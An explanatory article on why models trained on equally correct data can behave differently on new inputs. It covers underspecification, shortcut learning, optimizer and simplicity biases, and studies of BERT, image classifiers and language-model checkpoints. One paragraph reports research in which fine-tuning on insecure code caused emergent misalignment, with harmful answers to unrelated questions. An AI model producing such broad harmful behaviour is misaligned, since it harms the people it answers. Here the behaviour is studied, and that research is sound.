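# How training data with the same outcomes can produce models that behave differently on new inputs

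## How one set of correct examples can fit many solutions

No set of training examples covers every input a machine learning model will later receive. Different ways of producing outputs can agree on all the examples and disagree elsewhere, so two models can learn from the same correct data, pass the same tests and still behave differently in use. Researchers have studied this effect in fields ranging from image recognition and medical prediction to language models, under names including underspecification, shortcut learning and the Rashomon effect. Because language models learn from text, two of their training datasets can contain the same correct answers but differ in who wrote them, what reasons they give or what instructions come before them. Models trained on these datasets can also behave differently on new inputs.

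### Models, losses and held-out tests

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces an output, such as the label "cow". In training, an algorithm compares the model's output on each example with the correct output and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many times. The final weights determine the model's *solution*, which is how it produces outputs, including for inputs that were not in the training data.

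A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Practitioners therefore split the data at random before training and keep one part back. As the online textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains, the error on this held-out part estimates the error on fresh data, provided the fresh data come from the same source. That source, meaning the range of possible inputs and how often each occurs, is the *training distribution*. Write P for it, f for the model and ℓ for the loss on one example. The held-out test then estimates

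R(f) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from P.

An input that never occurs under P doesn't affect this average. Two models that agree on every input that occurs under P therefore have the same R(f), even if they differ on other inputs. A larger held-out set only makes the estimate of R(f) more precise.

Distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons are *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ systematically from the training inputs. Without some further assumption about how photographs and cartoons relate, a good score on held-out photographs doesn't show how well the classifier will do on cartoons.

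In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of this kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures and would pass a test on held-out pictures of the same kind: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Pictures with random object sizes would expose a network that counted pixels, but somebody has to decide first that shape is the intended rule. The network's design also mattered, since a convolutional network, which applies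 the same filters at every position in a picture, could not have learned the position rule. A training procedure's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

Held-out tests still have a good record of ranking models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that models that rank higher on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also rank higher on many other datasets. The order held even when researchers retrained the models on a dataset they had designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. But a model's accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, and a ranking can't distinguish between models with the same score.

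### A worked example with two features

Suppose each input has two features, x1 and x2, and the correct label y is either +1 or −1. In the training data both features always equal the label. The model is w1x1 + w2x2, with two weights to learn. On any training example its output is (w1 + w2)y, and because y² = 1 the squared error comes to

((w1 + w2)y − y)² = (w1 + w2 − 1)².

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, and it is zero for every pair with w1 + w2 = 1. More examples of the same kind would not narrow the choice, since each gives the same equation. Held-out examples also have x1 = x2, so each of these pairs gets a perfect held-out score.

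On the new input (+1, −1) the two features conflict for the first time, and the output is w1 − w2.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Output on any training or held-out input | Output on (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | y | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | y | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | y | −0.8 |

Suppose x1 stands for the shape of a cow and x2 for grass in the background. The new input is then a cow on a beach. The first model labels it a cow, the last one does not, and the middle one favors neither label. Along the line of perfect fits, w1 − w2 equals 2w1 − 1, which can take any value, so the training data place no limit on the output for this input.

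One extra example, with input (+1, −1), would determine the weights. If its correct label is +1, then w1 − w2 must equal 1 and only the weights (1, 0) fit; if the label is −1, only (0, 1) fits. Either label could be correct, depending on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that a bird classifier should use shape and ignore the background, whereas colour or texture may be a better guide for traffic signs or medical images. The dataset doesn't determine which label is correct, and more data from the same distribution cannot do so either. Training still returns one pair of weights, which depends on the starting weights and the algorithm.

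Many solutions can also fit the same data in models that people rely on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, almost everybody is still susceptible, and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a five-day infection gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a ten-day infection. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the form of the model was correct. Even so, two parameter pairs that fitted the early counts identically gave peak infection numbers that differed by orders of magnitude.

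### Underspecification, overfitting and unsuitable data

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. This causes problems only if the models disagree where people use them. In its full sense, *underspecification* means that the models also differ out of distribution.

Teney and colleagues try to quantify underspecification. Their definition uses the largest subset of models, among all those a given architecture can express, whose members have low training error, have low held-out error, and disagree with one another on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The degree of underspecification is the share of all expressible models that this subset contains. Read literally, the last requirement is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks they consider, because three models cannot all disagree on the same input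 when there are only two possible labels. In practice they train several models at once, push each to rely on different features, and use the number that still fit the data as a looser but usable measure.

Overfitting differs from underspecification because an overfitted model does poorly on held-out data, while an underspecified procedure produces models that do well on it. For example, a polynomial with enough terms can pass exactly through every training point and miss badly in between. Testing on held-out data reveals this problem, and more data from the same distribution usually helps.

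Data can also be wrong for the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate model on such data has to use the ink. That model will then make mistakes on patients no doctor has examined yet. The same problem arises in the two-feature example if x2 still always equals y but x1 matches it only nine times in ten. The examples where the features conflict then also require w2 − w1 = 1, which leaves (0, 1) as the only perfect fit. If the task was really about x1, every well-trained model will be wrong in the same way.

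To tell whether a problem comes from the data or the training procedure, researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If all the copies share a defect, the data is the likely cause. If they score alike on held-out data but behave differently on new inputs, the procedure is underspecified. The remedies also differ. Removing a model's reliance on ink lowers its held-out accuracy, but when the procedure is underspecified, one of the equally good fits may already behave as wanted.

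### Same score and same output

Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 data points in four groups of 25, one for each combination of two features. The label is positive when exactly one feature is present. No straight-line rule can classify all four groups correctly. Four rules tie for the best accuracy, 75%, and each gets a different group wrong, so any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points.

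When two models give different answers to the same example, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of examples they disagree on cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues prove that if the best model has error rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the data. If R and ε are both zero, the models agree on every scored example, so any difference between them lies on inputs outside the test.

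How to look for differences therefore depends on how good the models are. If they are imperfect, comparing their answers item by item on an existing test can be enough. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* for two language models whose scores differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. They found that one model was better at ordering adjectives and the other at a kind of logic puzzle. If the models fit perfectly, someone has to build a *stress test*, made up of inputs on which equally well-fitting solutions may disagree.

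Models can produce identical outputs for different reasons. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how equally accurate models can imply different explanations of the same data. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that disagree on individual inputs from models that give an input the same label based on different features. The models with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are an example of the second kind, because they give the same output on every training input but each relies mostly on a different feature. Models are *outcome-equivalent* when they score equally well on the training distribution, whether or not they agree on each input.

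### How language models learn from text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual loss for a text x1, …, xT:

L = −Σ log P(xt | x1, …, xt−1).

Each token adds a term to the loss, and the term is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Pretraining minimises this loss over a huge body of general text. Developers then train the model further in post-training.

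In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model trains to reproduce example responses written by people or other models. The loss is normally the same as in pretraining, so the model learns the wording and the order of steps along with the answer.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying fixed ones. A scoring rule gives each response a reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The rule may be a second model that predicts human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises all of post-training around whether the training text comes from outside the model or from the model itself. Outside text can show a model behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce alone, while RL works on what the model already does.

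*Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often a larger one. In the simplest version, the teacher writes responses and the student undergoes SFT on them. In a narrower, older sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provide much more information than the one token the teacher sampled. In recent variants, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token.

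A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before its final answer, including intermediate calculations, checks and false starts. Developers now commonly use traces for distillation. Traces can be very long, and according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), developers typically cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. A student model may therefore train on a trace that stops before the answer.

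### Two datasets that pass the same check

Two datasets can answer the question "What is 15 × 12?" using different steps. One has the response "15 × 10 = 150, 15 × 2 = 30, total 180", and the other has "30 × 12 = 360, half of that is 180". A program that compares the final number with 180 accepts both. Datasets are *outcome-equivalent* when their final answers or actions pass the same check.

In the two-feature example, there was one dataset, and the training procedure determined which solution the model learned. Here the training data differ, and they count as equal only under the check. Under SFT the loss covers every token, so the two responses are different targets, and a model that reproduces one of them with near certainty has a high loss on the other. If the resulting models behave differently on new questions, part of the cause is the difference in their training text. Each dataset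 alone is still underspecified, because it fits many solutions. A student that has seen only the halving trick on even multiples of 15 could have learned to halve, or to do whatever one does with a 15.

When RL rewards only the final number, the same two responses earn the same reward. The wording that separates them in SFT doesn't affect the score, so many solutions again fit equally well.

It is hard to tell from a final answer how somebody reached it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a pipeline of language models and filters produced 3,453 distinct, plausible lines of reasoning for the wrong answers observed on 1,848 school mathematics questions, an average of 1.87 per question. The study simulates pupils in only one subject, but people can also reach correct answers in different ways, as the multiplication example shows.

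Some evidence suggests that the reasoning in a training example can matter more to a student model than the answer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 collected traces with training on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. The model trained on all the traces learned to spend more effort on harder problems, while the model trained only on correct traces largely did not. The filter had removed many of the long, exploratory attempts at difficult questions. It had also removed more than half of the data, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the amount or length of text. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions, final answers and quantity of text the same, and change only who wrote the reasoning or what it contains.

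## How far equally good models diverge

Models that differ only in their random seed can have similar held-out scores but behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in image classifiers, medical systems and language models, and much of the later work on underspecification builds on or qualifies their results.

### Retraining with a new seed

For each system, the researchers trained several copies with the same procedure, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor choice. They confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out score, then ran stress tests on all of them. Some tests scored one subgroup of the ordinary test data at a time. Others used altered or newly collected inputs, or changed a single detail of an input to see whether the output changed. Where they had enough copies, the researchers also checked whether those with slightly higher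 held-out scores did better on the stress test. If so, small differences in general quality could explain the spread in stress-test results.

The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, each trained on ImageNet. They also used BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 times. One stress test, ImageNet-C, corrupts the ordinary test photographs, for example by pixelating them. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

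| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones. BiT did better on every test, but its copies still varied, most on images with altered contrast.

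The medical results were less uniform. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Only 287 images came from that camera type, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but the difference was still significant after accounting for this (p = 0.007). Two copies gave equally reliable risk estimates on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the fifth. The evidence was weak for a system that classifies skin conditions. The researchers compared ten copies on four skin types, and only one type showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). That result would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

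Another system predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The records contain physiological measurements, but they also show when staff ordered blood tests, which they may do more often for patients who need closer monitoring. A model that relies on such habits may fail in a hospital with different routines. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network types, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on held-out data. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between versions. The changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly at different points in the patients' records.

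Researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. When the resulting 100 models rated how similar two sentences are, their ratings all had correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. A stress test compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between the gap in ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Models with higher held-out scores did not show a clearly stronger or weaker link, so good performance on the task did not require a strong gender association. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender associations, which shows that fine-tuning had not erased differences that arose in pretraining.

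Simple models can diverge as well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Genetic variants often occur together in groups, so each model could use a different variant from each group. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The models' ranking in one population was only weakly correlated with their ranking in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

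### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT changed. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

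The researchers then used HANS, a stress test for shortcuts a model could learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. A model using it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Across all the pairs where word overlap misleads, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Random guessing would score 50%.

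The copies performed much more consistently on other parts of HANS. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly every copy wrongly concluded that the student stopped the doctor, and none scored above 4%. Since all the copies share this defect, it probably comes from the data or from the pretrained model they started with. The results on subject-object swaps suggest underspecification, because some copies handled the swaps far better than others.

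D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained versions of BERT and found that the pretraining seed mattered too. Held-out accuracy barely predicted the HANS score (rank correlation 0.07). A copy's result on one stress test was a poor predictor of its result on most others, so the copies did not simply divide into robust and fragile ones.

Some of the spread between seeds arises because a finite test set, by chance, suits some copies better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation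 reflected real differences between copies. Test noise is unlikely to explain the HANS results. If errors were independent and random, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points even on a test of only 100 sentence pairs, but it was 17 points on the subject-object swaps.

The copies may also form distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted McCoy's 100 copies by where their weights lie. The copies that handled word overlap relatively well were in different basins from those that failed. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

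### When held-out accuracy predicts performance elsewhere

In many settings, held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on new data very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's held-out accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line after they rescaled both axes.

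The rescaling uses the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches out the crowded region near 100%. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b.

Every model loses accuracy by a predictable amount. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, a model with 84.1% held-out accuracy scores 75.8% on the new data, and one with 97.7% scores 91.9%.

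For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set of the same kind. It accounted for 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where each model's score came from its worst region. Changing the network's size, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

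Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise with a simple model of the data. Suppose each class forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions, centred at +μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has held-out accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now let the new data have centres at ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and standard deviation γσ. Substituting these values gives

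Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

Only the last term can separate two classifiers with equal held-out accuracy. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and the line remains. The term can be large if the shift aligns with a direction that one classifier relies on. D'Amour and colleagues found the same in a simple neural network, where a small shift chosen to hurt one trained copy tripled its error but barely affected another copy with the same held-out error.

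The line also fails on some real data. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on a new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, and the line then accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, the line accounted for 93%.

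On some datasets, models with higher held-out accuracy tend to do worse on data from a different distribution. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, saving a copy after every pass through the data. For nearly every network, the copies with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. When the researchers pooled all ten networks but plotted only the copies from the tenth pass, the trade-off disappeared, and the copies had similar accuracy on familiar hospitals but varying accuracy on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because those studies compared too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse relations, to differing extents, in four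 of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, because the training objective rewards features that mislead on the new data. The surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs raises the same problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong labels can contribute too, because noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

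### How both findings can hold

Miller and colleagues see "no clear contradiction" between their results and D'Amour's. One reason is that the studies compare different sets of models. A plot that runs from poor models to excellent ones can show a nearly perfect line even if models with the same held-out accuracy differ somewhat. The image results of D'Amour and colleagues show both patterns. BiT beats ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on every stress test in the table, which fits the line, although BiT's extra pretraining data may also have helped. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to which will do better on pixelated images.

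Models with nearly equal average accuracy can also disagree on particular inputs. The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different labels to 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

Pooling can hide a consistent failure in the same way. Suppose that as models' held-out scores improve, their accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on four fifths of the new examples and falls from 60% to 40% on the rest. Average accuracy still rises, from 60% to 72%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in widely used benchmarks. As MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains, they trained thousands of models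 and looked for new examples that the models with the best held-out accuracy got wrong. They separated out examples that were simply hard to classify. The groups they found were coherent in meaning, which matters because a search over many possible groups will turn up some bad ones by chance. Within these groups, the usual positive relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new examples did not hold.

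Which finding matters more depends on the use. Held-out accuracy is often good enough for choosing between two architectures when the data will change only mildly. It is a poor guide when ten trained versions of one model have the same score and one of them has to work at a new hospital.

### Sudden changes within one training run

A single training run also produces many models, since developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Neighbouring checkpoints have seen almost the same data and usually have similar losses and benchmark scores. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether neighbouring checkpoints also behave alike, using OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models with publicly released training data and checkpoints.

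In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. It ends with an unsolved sum such as 68 − 62. Two rules fit all the solved examples. Doing the arithmetic gives 6 for the last sum, while adding one to the previous answer gives 33. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to predetermined answers, so a badly formatted response could not affect the score.

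OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, chose the arithmetic answer 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% of the time at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time at 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its results on ten common datasets remained stable throughout.

Similar jumps appeared in other tests. In one, the prompt labelled positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive, and checkpoints varied in whether they followed the new labels or the usual ones. In another, the prompt listed about 90 facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onward, OLMo3-32B identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. That test has only five questions per historical figure, so a change on one or two of them moves the score a lot.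 The arithmetic test has 494 items, so its collapse is harder to attribute to a few unusual questions.

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

- General noise in the evaluations would also have shown up on the ten common datasets.
- An all-or-nothing score can exaggerate a small change, but the jumps remained when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers.
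- The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for their size, so they were not undertrained.
- A change in the mix of training data could not be responsible, because all the checkpoints came from the general pretraining stage, where the data was in random order.
- The weights might have been bouncing around from step to step. But when the researchers took a checkpoint and trained it for one more step, its answers hardly changed, even with a very large step.

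The single-step test shows that the behaviour is locally stable, but neighbouring checkpoints in the arithmetic example are about 20 billion tokens apart, so a slower oscillation over many steps could still contribute to the jumps between them. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues propose that a model learns shallow mechanisms early in training, such as continuing a visible pattern, and that more general mechanisms, such as doing the sum, then have to compete with them for a limited number of weights. The data in each stretch of training may determine which mechanisms prevail. Larger models did follow the general rule more often. On a letter-counting test, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo3 scored near 0% throughout pretraining, while the larger version often succeeded. But larger models showed the same jumps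 on harder tasks.

A small experiment supports the claim about data. Researchers continued training one checkpoint on different selections of the original pretraining data. With randomly chosen text, performance on the arithmetic test kept jumping. With text from stretches of the original run that had favoured arithmetic, the model settled on arithmetic, and with text from stretches that had favoured continuing the pattern, it settled on that instead. The choice of data can therefore control behaviour on this test, though the idea that the two mechanisms compete for weights remains a hypothesis.

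A checkpoint that follows one misleading pattern does not necessarily follow others. Across OLMo3 checkpoints, the correlation between results on two film-review datasets with reversed labels was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. When Wen and colleagues paraphrased a dataset without changing its content, results on the two versions rose and fell together. Correlations were higher in larger models, but a checkpoint's behaviour still depended heavily on the task. The researchers did find a few checkpoints that were strong or weak across most of their tests, and used them to study how to choose a starting point for further training.

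The checkpoint also affects what a model learns from later data. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same examples of insecure computer code, then measured the probability each model gave to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier research had found that such training can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples. In this experiment, fine-tuning made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction changed repeatedly along the training run. An experiment that fine-tunes only one checkpoint could therefore give the opposite result from the same experiment on a neighbouring checkpoint.

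## Why training favours some solutions over others

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, the one a model learns depends on its initial weights, how the algorithm updates them, how the network turns weights into outputs, and what the model learned earlier. A version of the two-feature example shows the effect of each.

### One dataset, four outcomes

Suppose the first feature is now three times as large as the second, so that x1 = 3y and x2 = y. The model is still w1x1 + w2x2. Its output on any training example is (3w1 + w2)y, and the loss is

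L = (3w1 + w2 − 1)².

Every pair of weights with 3w1 + w2 = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The two slopes are

∂L/∂w1 = 6(3w1 + w2 − 1) and ∂L/∂w2 = 2(3w1 + w2 − 1),

so w1 always moves three times as far as w2. Start from (0, 0) and multiply each slope by 0.01 to get the size of the step. The first step leads to (0.06, 0.02), with output 0.2y, and the second to (0.108, 0.036), with output 0.36y. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The only perfect fit with that ratio is (0.3, 0.1). The larger feature then supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output, or 90%.

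An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each slope changes both weights by equal amounts and stops at (0.25, 0.25). The larger feature now supplies 75% of the output.

The network's design also affects which solution training finds. Suppose each weight is the square of an adjustable number, w = u², which imitates a network with two layers. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and its feature, so its growth compounds. When w2 has grown by a factor of g, w1 has grown by a factor of g³. If both weights start at 0.001, gradient descent with very small steps ends near (0.331, 0.007), where the larger feature supplies 99% of the output.

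Finally, suppose the original model first trains on examples that contain only the smaller feature, with x1 = 0. It learns the weights (0, 1). When the larger feature appears, the loss is already zero, so the weights don't change.

To see how the four models differ, reverse the larger feature and keep the smaller one, which gives the input (−3y, y).

| Training | Final weights | Share of output from larger feature | Output with larger feature reversed |
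|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (0.3, 0.1) | 90% | −0.8y |
| Equal steps from zero | (0.25, 0.25) | 75% | −0.5y |
| Gradient descent with squared weights | (0.331, 0.007) | 99% | −0.99y |
| Gradient descent after training on the smaller feature | (0, 1) | 0% | y |

The first three models follow the larger feature, with different degrees of confidence, and the last follows the smaller one. The units of measurement also matter. Dividing x1 by three removes no information, but it would make gradient descent from zero rely equally on both features.

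### Changing only the optimizer

The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect in real networks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and added to each picture one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. Either the handwriting or the pixel was therefore enough to find the label. They trained one copy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step, and another with Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have used for large language models. They then tested both on pictures in which the pixel's position indicated the wrong digit. The SGD model relied more on the handwriting, and the Muon model more on the pixel.

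Muon evens out each update across the main directions of a weight matrix, rather than across single weights as in the equal-steps example. Dragutinović and colleagues show that, in simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. Which optimiser is better depends on the data. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD started to favour it, and Muon did better on the handwriting.

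In another of their experiments, a network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, all of which expressed the same simple function. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. The network fitted the training data perfectly with both SGD and the simplified Muon, but it gave the right answers on unseen pairings only when trained with SGD.

Knowing which optimizer was used is not enough to predict the result. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), Muon learns features in parallel when it computes each update from the full dataset, but small batches can make it learn the strongest features first.

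### Preference for simple features

Researchers often describe the inductive bias of neural networks as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to settle on simple solutions when more complex ones fit too. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity, for artificial data, by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest feature in the paper needs one piece to separate the positive examples from the negative ones, while a more complex feature, along which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

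The researchers trained networks on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features left accuracy unchanged, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

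The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In one dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a less absolute preference. They measured how easily a linear readout could recover a feature from an untrained network's internal activity. In their images, colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two of these features both predicted the label, the trained network represented the easier one much more clearly. Researchers can therefore use an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which feature the trained network will represent more clearly.

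Researchers also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature or a harder but more reliable one. The hard feature, which required combining inputs, matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it. The network relied on the easy feature when that feature was right 80% of the time, but relied on the hard one when the easy feature was much less reliable.

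These experiments measure simplicity in different ways, and the measures may disagree. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that "feature" has no general definition, so researchers test for simplicity bias on datasets built to contain obvious features. A single pixel seems simpler than a handwritten digit, but models trained with SGD relied more on the digit until the pixel was bright enough. Researchers who explain results by simplicity have to specify in advance which feature counts as simple, because otherwise the explanation can fit any result.

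The amount of data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. For N training examples, the ideal learner minimises

(bits to describe the model) + N × (extra bits per example from imperfect predictions).

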